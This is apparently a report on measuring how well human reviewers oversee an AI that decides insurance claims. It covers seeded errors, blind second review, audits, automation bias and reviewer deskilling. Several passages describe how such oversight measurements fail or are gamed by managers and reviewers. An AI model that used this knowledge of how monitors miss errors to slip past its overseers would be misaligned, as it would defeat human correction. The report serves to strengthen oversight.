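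The service missed 15 cancers, including seven that all six radiologists found in the laboratory, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The laboratory session had a different number of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that it was a study. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

The effect can be much larger. In a game where players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, they spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science). *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare items to drifting attention.

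Searching an image differs from reading a claim, so assessors shouldn't expect the same percentages when reviewers check claims. But if reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, their catch rate will fall as the AI improves, even though fewer wrong decisions may get through. At the miss rates in Evans and colleagues' study, readers would miss 60 cancers in 1,000 mammograms if 500 showed cancer, but only three if ten did. An assessor should therefore always report the AI's error rate alongside the catch rate.

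### People checking language models

Language models make checking harder in one respect, because their wrong answers tend to read as well as their right ones. In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a defect that triggered no failure. Participants were good at finding the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Laziness was not always the reason, since some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

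The good result matters as much as the bad one, because organisations can turn some silent errors into visible failures. In the burst-pipe claim, simple software could compare the February invoice with the description of the leak and show a red warning that the invoice is for a boiler. Catching the error would then no longer depend on the reviewer happening to doubt a fluent paragraph.

Giving people a record of everything the AI did is less effective. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise an AI agent that used a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

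*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who found which mistakes when a person and several AI agents ran real scientific experiments together. The human detected 12 per cent of the agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26 per cent in a third. Other agents found many of the rest, usually through code and logs, whereas the human could check whether the results made physical sense. A reviewer with a low catch rate may be catching errors that no software would, so an assessor should look at which errors reviewers catch as well as how many.

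### Why the override rate can't settle the matter

The earlier arithmetic on override rates assumed that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Real reviewers do, so the fuller formula is

override rate = (AI error rate × catch rate) + (share of outputs that are correct × rate at which reviewers wrongly change them).

Suppose reviewers at two offices wrongly change 0.5 per cent of the files the AI got right. At the first office, the AI is wrong on 4 per cent of files and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors. At the second, the AI is wrong on 1.2 per cent and reviewers catch every error. The table shows the results for 10,000 files at each office, assuming that reviewers correct every error they catch.

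| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 400 | 120 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 120 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 48 | 49 |
| Overrides | 168 (1.7%) | 169 (1.7%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 328 | 49 |

The first office sends out almost seven times as many wrong decisions as the second, but their override rates are the same. Checking whether the overrides were justified wouldn't reveal the difference either, because 71 per cent of them are right at both offices. The offices differ only in the files that reviewers accepted, of which 280 are wrong at the first office and none at the second.

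The trend in the override rate is no more informative than its level. The rate could fall from 3 to 1.7 per cent because the AI improved or because reviewers stopped reading.

### Seeded errors

The quickest way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch is to plant known errors among real cases, as airports already do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require the system, and screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take more training.

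The best seeds are the AI's own past errors, collected from audits and appeals and kept in their original wording. If there are too few, the assessor can take files with known answers and alter the AI's output. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists useful alterations, although they were designed for scientific manuscripts and tested on AI reviewers. One kind changes a number so that it contradicts a table elsewhere, another reverses a conclusion, and another overstates the evidence. In a claims office, these might become a wrong policy start date, an exclusion that the policy doesn't contain, and "wear and tear" where the plumber wrote only "possible corrosion". Some seeds should lead to wrongful refusals and others to wrongful payments.

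The assessor must also stop a seeded error from reaching a customer. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names and record numbers, blocked them from official interpretation, and revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report.

If reviewers catch 18 of 60 seeds, the catch rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 43 per cent. The interval is wide, but it rules out any claim that reviewers catch most of these errors. Halving its width would take about four times as many seeds. Sixty seeds are also too few to rank individual reviewers. With eight reviewers, each would see seven or eight seeds. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors in the long run has about a 6 per cent chance of missing all of eight seeds, so this could easily happen to someone in a team of eight.

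The pace of seeding matters as much as the number of seeds. The claims office described earlier sends its eight reviewers 180 flagged files a day. If the AI is wrong on 1 per cent of these, a week's 900 files contain nine real errors, and adding all 60 seeds in that week would raise the share of wrong files to 7 per cent. Reviewers would soon notice that the AI seemed to be making more errors than usual. Adding one seed a day for 60 working days would raise the share only to about 1.5 per cent and take about 12 hours of reviewing time in total.

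Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are if they are easier to spot than real errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI model to plant contradictions in scientific papers and had people rate 50 of them. The raters judged that 34 per cent did not fit coherently with the sentences around them, though only 8 per cent sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer might notice such a sentence without understanding the claim. The assessor can check for this by asking a few experienced people, who are not being tested, to pick out the seeded errors from a mixed pile. If they can do so without opening the attachments, the errors are too easy to spot to be used in the test.

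A manager who wants a high score can plant obvious errors or warn the team which week to be careful. Telling reviewers in general terms that some errors are planted is fairer to them and seems to do little harm. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had all consented in writing to take part, yet none reported recognising an inserted case. The organisation should keep the dates and the kinds of planted error to itself.

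A reviewer can also score perfectly by rejecting everything, so the test needs to include files that the AI got right. Evans and colleagues included cancer-free mammograms as well as cancers, and found that radiologists in the clinic wrongly called 20 per cent of the cancer-free ones abnormal. When wrong changes are as rare as 0.5 per cent, a few dozen correct files won't reveal them, and it is better to have someone else re-examine a batch of the reviewer's overrides.

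Testing reviewers with seeded errors measures only how they handle the files that reach them, not whether there are errors in the files the AI settles alone.

### Blind second review

Blind second review avoids the problem of artificial errors because it uses real ones. The assessor draws a random sample of files that reviewers have finished and gives them to a second reviewer, who decides each one from scratch without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the second reviewer disagrees with either the first reviewer or the AI, a third person decides which answer is right without knowing where each came from. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the first reviewer changed.

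The main drawback is the time required. Reviewing 500 files a second time, at 12 minutes each, takes 100 hours. With an AI error rate of 4 per cent, those files contain about 20 errors. If the first reviewers caught six of them, the catch rate is again 30 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from about 15 to 52 per cent.

Combining the sample with the overrides, which the organisation already has on record, gives a somewhat tighter estimate:

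catch rate = (override rate × share of overrides that were right) ÷ AI error rate.

The claims office's reviewers handle 3,600 flagged files in twenty working days and override the AI on 1.7 per cent of them, or about 60 files. Suppose a panel re-examines all of these overrides and finds 43 justified. If the AI's error rate in the blind sample is 4 per cent, the AI made about 144 errors in the month, and the reviewers caught 30 per cent of them. Given the uncertainty in the error rate, the catch rate lies between roughly 20 and 46 per cent.

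Second reviewers can share the first reviewers' blind spots, especially if the same manager trained both groups or both work from a file that is missing a document. Agreement between them would then look like accuracy. They may also disagree on cases where competent people reasonably could, such as how much a ruined ceiling is worth, and it would be unfair to count each of these disagreements as an error. It helps to write down beforehand what counts as a wrong decision. The second reviewers should come from outside the team, and an organisation that has laid off its specialists may have to rehire a few of them for two weeks.

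The blinding is easy to break by accident. If the AI's summary is the first page of the file, the second reviewer sees the AI's answer and faces the same temptation to agree with it as the first reviewer.

### Sampling audits and the meaning of zero

A sampling audit measures how often the AI is wrong on cases that no reviewer saw, which helps show whether the routing system fails to send reviewers files they should have checked.

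Suppose the claims office audits 300 of the files the AI settled alone and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate about 5 per cent of such samples would contain no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In general, when an audit of *n* files finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Files audited, no errors found | Error rate could still be | Wrong files a day, out of 1,020 | Days needed at 60 audits a day |
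|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100 | half a day |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10 | 5 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1 | 50 |

About 10 errors a day may be acceptable if they delay payments of £40, but not if they deny people cancer treatment. In that case, the office would need the larger audit before it could reassure anyone. The limit also applies only to the batch as a whole. If the 300 files are split equally among ten types of claim, only 30 of each type have been checked, and the error rate for water damage claims alone could still be about 10 per cent.

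All of this assumes that auditors notice every error in the files they check. Errors should be rare among the cases that an AI settles confidently, and Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers when cancers were rare. If auditors also miss 30 per cent of errors, an audit of 300 files that finds none is consistent with an error rate as high as about 1.4 per cent. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the AI's answer where they can, and the assessor should add a few seeded errors to the audit. If the auditors miss all the seeded errors, their finding no real ones is not evidence that the AI is accurate.

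An organisation can improve its audit results without improving oversight by drawing the sample from a quiet month, leaving out files under appeal, or letting the manager of the AI project decide which findings were "minor". To prevent this, the assessor should choose the files by random number from the complete log, fix the sample size in advance, and keep the auditors' original notes.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's answer appears

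A low catch rate can mean that reviewers lack the skill to spot the errors, or that seeing the AI's recommendation first keeps them from noticing them. To tell which, the review software can withhold the recommendation on a random share of files, perhaps one in ten, until the reviewer has recorded a decision and a short reason. It then shows the recommendation, lets the reviewer change the decision, and logs the decisions made before and after.

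This works particularly well with seeds. Suppose reviewers see the AI's wrong answer first on 30 seeded files and get nine right. On another 30, they decide before seeing it and get 24 right. This means they have the skill to catch the errors, but seeing the AI's answer first makes them miss many. If they get only nine or ten right in both cases, hiding the answer won't help, and the organisation should look at their training and the information in the files.

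The second decision also matters, because people can abandon a correct judgement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study in which Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists AI results that were deliberately wrong. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, it misled them in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent). When they read the image first, they still revised a correct impression towards the wrong answer in 61 of 180 (34 per cent).

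Asking reviewers why they changed their minds helps to tell good changes from bad ones. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changes they made after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI. An override log would not show these changes in confidence, though they may well affect how carefully someone reads the next file.

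Reviewers under pressure can defeat the procedure by typing "pay" on every file to make the recommendation appear. Timestamps reveal this, because four seconds is too short to read an invoice. Hiding the recommendation also achieves little if reviewers know that the AI sends them mostly claims it recommends refusing, because they can then guess what it recommended.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

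The evidence is mixed on whether explanations of the AI's answers help reviewers who catch too few of its errors. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude from earlier studies that explanations do not reliably restore the right level of reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising other research, reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

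That distinction fits the newer experiments quite well. Radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study were misled about half as often when a heatmap showed which part of the image had influenced the AI. Among junior readers the rate fell from 41.7 to 20 per cent, although across all readers about one in five wrong AI results still misled them, AuntMinnieEurope reports. A heatmap points to a place in the image that a radiologist can check, whereas more reasoning from a language model is mostly more text from the same source. When a language model gave physicians biased answers about rare blood diseases, showing them more of its reasoning did not undo the harm, according to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025).

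A display meant to help reviewers can even do harm. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. An organisation that measured only speed would have considered the display a success. For the burst-pipe claim, it is probably sensible to show the February invoice beside the sentence that relies on it and leave out the longer explanation.

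Warnings about doubtful answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and three other language models were used to give each recommendation a score and a traffic light. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This evidence comes from a randomised trial, unlike most of the evidence on remedies. But half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than in a working claims office. The traffic light will also be green when all the models make the same mistake, and a reviewer may then check less closely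 than they would without it.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that making people decide first has reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, but Pesapane and colleagues' 34 per cent shows how much over-reliance can remain. Deciding first also requires a full unaided reading of every file, so it makes more sense for decisions that are hard to undo than as a rule for everything. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend such steps for high-impact actions, along with a justification in the reviewer's own words.

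Limiting the workload gives reviewers time they may need, but experiments on searching for rare targets suggest that time alone won't solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people afterwards whether they had been right. This remedy also produced more false alarms. However, these were short laboratory searches by people who were not short of time. A reviewer with 2.4 minutes for a file that takes 12 still needs a workload limit first.

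Becker and colleagues found that scattering the extra targets among ordinary trials also works, and in their first experiment, with 102 students, false alarms did not rise. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback. But it depended on how often the extra targets matched the real ones. People who practised on one letter got better at finding that letter, but not much better at finding another. Seeded errors may therefore improve reviewers' work as well as measure it, if the seeds keep changing. If the claims office seeds only wrong dates, its reviewers will probably get better at catching wrong dates but not much better at catching other errors. And if it stops seeding after the assessment, the catch rate it measured may not last.

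Paying people more for finding rare targets also helped in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether a second reviewer reduces misses of rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. A second reviewer for every file would undo much of the saving from the staff cut, so few organisations will want one outside their riskiest cases.

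An organisation can test any of these remedies on its own reviewers. To test a new screen, for example, it can give the screen to a randomly chosen half of them and seed the same number of errors into each group's work. Suppose each group gets 60 seeded errors, and the group with the old screen catches 18 while the group with the new one catches 30. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37, so the new screen probably helps, but it is unclear by how much. If the second group caught only 22, the difference could easily be luck, and the organisation would need several hundred seeded errors to find out.

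## Checking whether reviewers could still do the work themselves

Reviewers who catch most of the AI's errors today may be relying on skills they learned before the AI was introduced. An organisation can lose those skills because experts fall out of practice, because newcomers never learn the work, or because dismissed staff take their knowledge with them. Practice keeps experts skilled, but newcomers need teaching first, and neither practice nor teaching can recover what dismissed staff knew and never wrote down.

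### Experts who stop practising

The main evidence that using AI weakens experts' own skills comes from colonoscopies in Poland, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

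The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

But other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, doing almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The doctors may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long they spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but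 they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, so their earlier figures may have been partly luck.

The examinations done with AI in the second period are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, which is also below the old unaided rate. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. If AI helped at all in Poland, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were doing worse even with AI.

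Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small dataset. He is right about any one doctor, who did only about 40 unaided examinations in each period, but not about all 19 together. Two of the study's authors told the same outlet that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more careful in the journal, where they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. They were replying to several letters, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which has the same title as the study.

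*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study, and two other studies point the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and the less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

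The two studies may both be right, and one researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That is only mildly reassuring for an employer, because the remaining reviewers will keep using it.

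*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 examinations over three years at a Japanese centre that put AI in half its examination rooms. It found no decline in detection in the examinations done without AI. Doctors who started with good detection rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

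A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, and this concern is about using AI rather than losing skill. But it is a good reason to count serious errors separately when testing reviewers' skill too.

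Deskilling among these doctors is therefore plausible but unproven. Reviewers may be at greater risk than the doctors were, because the doctors still did nearly half of the Polish examinations in the second period without AI. In the claims office with eight reviewers, the AI settles 85 per cent of files before anyone sees them and makes a recommendation on the rest, so the reviewers get no unaided practice unless the office arranges it.

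### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

People can retain some skills despite long neglect. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flight controls off, but the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact.

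The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A claims reviewer can fail in the same way, by noticing that a refusal looks odd but approving it without opening the invoice.

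Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots' skills before the pilots began flying automated aircraft, so the experiment shows that some skills were weak but does not measure a decline. A 1971 study that they describe did measure one. Researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

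Reviewing a claim relies almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded in pilots, and has no equivalent of manual flying. Practice probably helps, but it has to be varied. Pilots who had rehearsed instrument failures in regular training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

A person who starts work after the AI is introduced may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that would write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

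The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group about two thirds. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers in the other group did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is the skill closest to a reviewer's. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI scored higher because they ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves.

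The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
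| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked questions scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over months of work. The assistant was GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to harm learning more, because the user doesn't have to think up a question, but they did not test this.

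More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced reviewers may also learn less with AI, for example when an insurer starts covering electric cars and they first see claims for damaged batteries.

A claims office can apply the more promising patterns with little extra effort. Trainees can write down what they think the February invoice is for before they see the AI's paragraph about the leak, or find the line in the file that each of the AI's statements relies on. A trainee who only reads the paragraph and clicks "approve" is working like the four programmers who had the AI write everything.

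### Whether there will be newcomers at all

Training methods don't matter if an organisation stops hiring juniors. IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for what its chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, called "all these jobs that we are being told AI can do". Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that the company declined to give numbers, so nobody outside IBM can tell whether tripling means hundreds of people or thousands.

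IBM's leaders argue that hiring juniors now avoids a shortage of mid-level staff later, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*. Fortune (2026) took the plan as a sign that companies are realising they can't cut young workers out of the pipeline for long, but one company's hiring plan is weak evidence for that. IBM itself cites Yale research that describes fears of AI displacing workers as "largely speculative". It is reasonable to plan for a shortage of future reviewers, but the shortage is still a forecast.

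The new jobs may also teach less than the old ones did. According to LaMoreaux in Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so IBM is rewriting them. Junior developers now spend less time coding and more with clients, and junior human resources staff step in when a chatbot falls short. The HR staff therefore start with the cases the chatbot couldn't handle, without first having handled routine ones. Bainbridge foresaw this problem for the successors of control-room operators. An assessor should therefore ask what new reviewers do in their first year as well as how many the organisation hires.

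### Knowledge that leaves with the staff: Ford

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said in June 2026 that the carmaker had "mistakenly" expected AI and its existing design requirements to produce a high-quality product, according to Quartz (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Over three years, Ford took on about 350 experienced engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, describes their job as mentoring younger workers and getting more out of the AI.

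Some commentators went well beyond this. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* says that Ford had introduced AI "to replace human inspection" and then brought back more than 300 quality inspectors. But in the remarks news outlets quoted, Ford's executives talked about engineers and technical specialists, and did not say that Ford had dismissed them because of AI. The 350 also included new hires as well as returning staff. Ford also kept using AI, adding more than 100,000 AI-powered validation tests, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*.

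Ford then topped the research firm J.D. Power's 2026 ranking of new-car quality for the first time since 2010. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* credits the hiring with helping. The hiring may well have helped, but Ford had also doubled its safety team over two years and begun testing critical systems until they failed, according to The Detroit News. The case is decent evidence that Ford's managers came to value what the veterans knew, but much weaker evidence of how much quality Ford lost without them.

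The missing knowledge also weakened the automated systems. Poon said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it". If an insurer dismisses the only person who knows which local builders inflate their estimates, the reviewers can't spot those estimates and nobody can teach the AI to. The assessor should ask who supplied the rules and examples behind the AI's decisions, and how many of those people the organisation could still contact.

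An organisation can save some of this knowledge by asking departing specialists to work through their hardest old cases aloud, recording their reasons, and paying a few of them to stay on call. Ford, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna could still find people to hire when they changed their minds. An insurer whose only expert on sinking foundations has retired abroad may not find a replacement.

### Skills an organisation can let go

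Keeping every old skill would be wasteful. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with the use of calculators and autopilots. For example, a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, skill reallocation becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

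This argument seems right, and it gets stronger as AI improves. An organisation can let a skill go if something other than that skill catches the AI's errors, and if the work can wait or move to another system when the AI is unavailable. Few people need long division, because calculators hardly ever make mistakes and every phone has one. But people still need enough sense of numbers to notice that they have typed an extra zero.

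Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, partly because anyone can fix a syntax mistake with a quick search, and tested whether people could understand code and find its faults. In the claims office, reviewers can safely forget the price of plaster if a reliable database supplies it. They can safely forget what a boiler-service invoice looks like only if other software flags such invoices, and the office should plant a few to check that it does.

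An organisation that says it no longer needs a skill should be able to show test results for both errors and outages. It can plant errors that reviewers would need the skill to find, and count how many its other checks catch. It can also switch the AI off for one type of claim for a day and see whether the backlog is tolerable. If it has done neither, it doesn't yet know whether it can do without the skill.

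### Testing reviewers without the AI

To test the skills worth keeping, the assessor gives reviewers files with known answers and no AI recommendation, then repeats the test with different files a few months later. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. A reviewer's accuracy with the AI might stay at 95 per cent for two years while her unaided accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent, and only the unaided figure would show the loss.

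Suppose each of the claims office's eight reviewers decides 40 such files, which takes each reviewer eight hours at 12 minutes a file. Testing every three months would then take about 2 per cent of the team's productive time. If the team gets 90 per cent right, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and the office could not distinguish a fall of less than about five points between two tests from chance. For one reviewer the margin is about nine points, so a single poor score is no reason to discipline anyone.

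As the Polish study shows, reviewers' scores can fall even if their skill hasn't, because the second set of files is harder than the first or because they have twice as much other work that week. The office can keep the tests comparable by collecting a large pool of old files, sorting them by type and difficulty, and drawing each test from the pool in the same proportions. It should also time the reviewers, because someone who now needs 25 minutes for a file that used to take 12 has lost some skill even if she still gets it right.

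Ideally the office would run the first test before it introduces the AI. If it is too late, the office can use old audit results as a rough baseline or pay a few former specialists to take the same test.

Keeping AI out of an unaided test is hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a strict warning. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. An office can run the test on a computer with no access to AI tools, and make cheating less tempting by promising not to use individual scores in appraisals.

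How often to test reviewers depends on how quickly their skill fades. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought. Testing reviewers every three to six months seems a sensible start, and the office can test less often if scores stay level.

### Keeping some cases for people alone

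A test every few months measures reviewers' skill but gives them little practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. An office can do the same with individual files by setting its routing rule to send reviewers a random share of ordinary files without the AI's recommendation.

If the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, having them decide files without it will lead to more wrong decisions for customers. The office can prevent most of these extra errors by running the AI on the same files and hiding its answers until the reviewer has decided. The software then compares the two answers, and a colleague settles any disagreement before the letter goes out. The reviewer also learns straight away when she has missed something.

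Files reserved this way can replace the sampling audit, because the disagreements also help show how often the AI is wrong. The claims office could spend its daily audit time on 60 reserved files instead. It should still run the tests with known answers, because a reviewer and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

Sixty reserved files a day is seven or eight for each reviewer, compared with the 30 that each handled before the AI arrived. That may be enough to keep an expert in practice, but a trainee would learn slowly. A new reviewer who has to decide 3,000 ordinary files before working alone would once have needed 100 working days, or about five months. At seven or eight files a day, she would need 400 days, or about 20 months. The office could give trainees most of the reserved files, but then it couldn't keep all eight experts in full practice.

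If flagged files take 20 minutes each, the eight reviewers have no time for reserved files. The office will then drop this practice first, because nobody outside will notice that it has stopped. An assessor should ask for last month's count of reserved files rather than the policy requiring them.

### Counting who could train a successor

For each type of case, the assessor lists the people who have recently passed an unaided test on it, and then notes which of them could train somebody else, since not everyone who can do the work can teach it. The assessor also asks when the last of these trainers is due to retire and how long training takes. The result for the claims office might look like this.

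| Type of claim | Can decide it unaided | Could train a successor | Years until the last trainer retires | Years needed to train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| Water damage | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Sinking foundations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The latest time to start training is

years until the last trainer retires − years needed to train a successor.

For sinking foundations the answer is minus one year, so the office should have started training a replacement a year ago. It now has to borrow an expert from elsewhere, persuade its own expert to stay longer, or show that it can do without the skill.

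For water damage, the office may have less than the four years that retirement dates suggest, because people also resign or fall ill. If each of the two trainers has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both will leave within four years is nearly one in four. With only one trainer, the chance of losing that person would be almost one in two. The figure for two trainers assumes that they leave independently, but another round of job cuts could remove both on the same day.

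## Applying the legal tests of human involvement

A claims office with one remaining expert on sinking foundations may have a legal problem as well as a practical one. Under several laws, a decision counts as automated unless a competent person with the power to change it really considered it. These laws contain very little about staffing, but a team that has shrunk from forty reviewers to eight may be able to meet those conditions for only some of its cases. The company must then follow the rules on automated decisions for the rest.

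### Automated decisions under the GDPR

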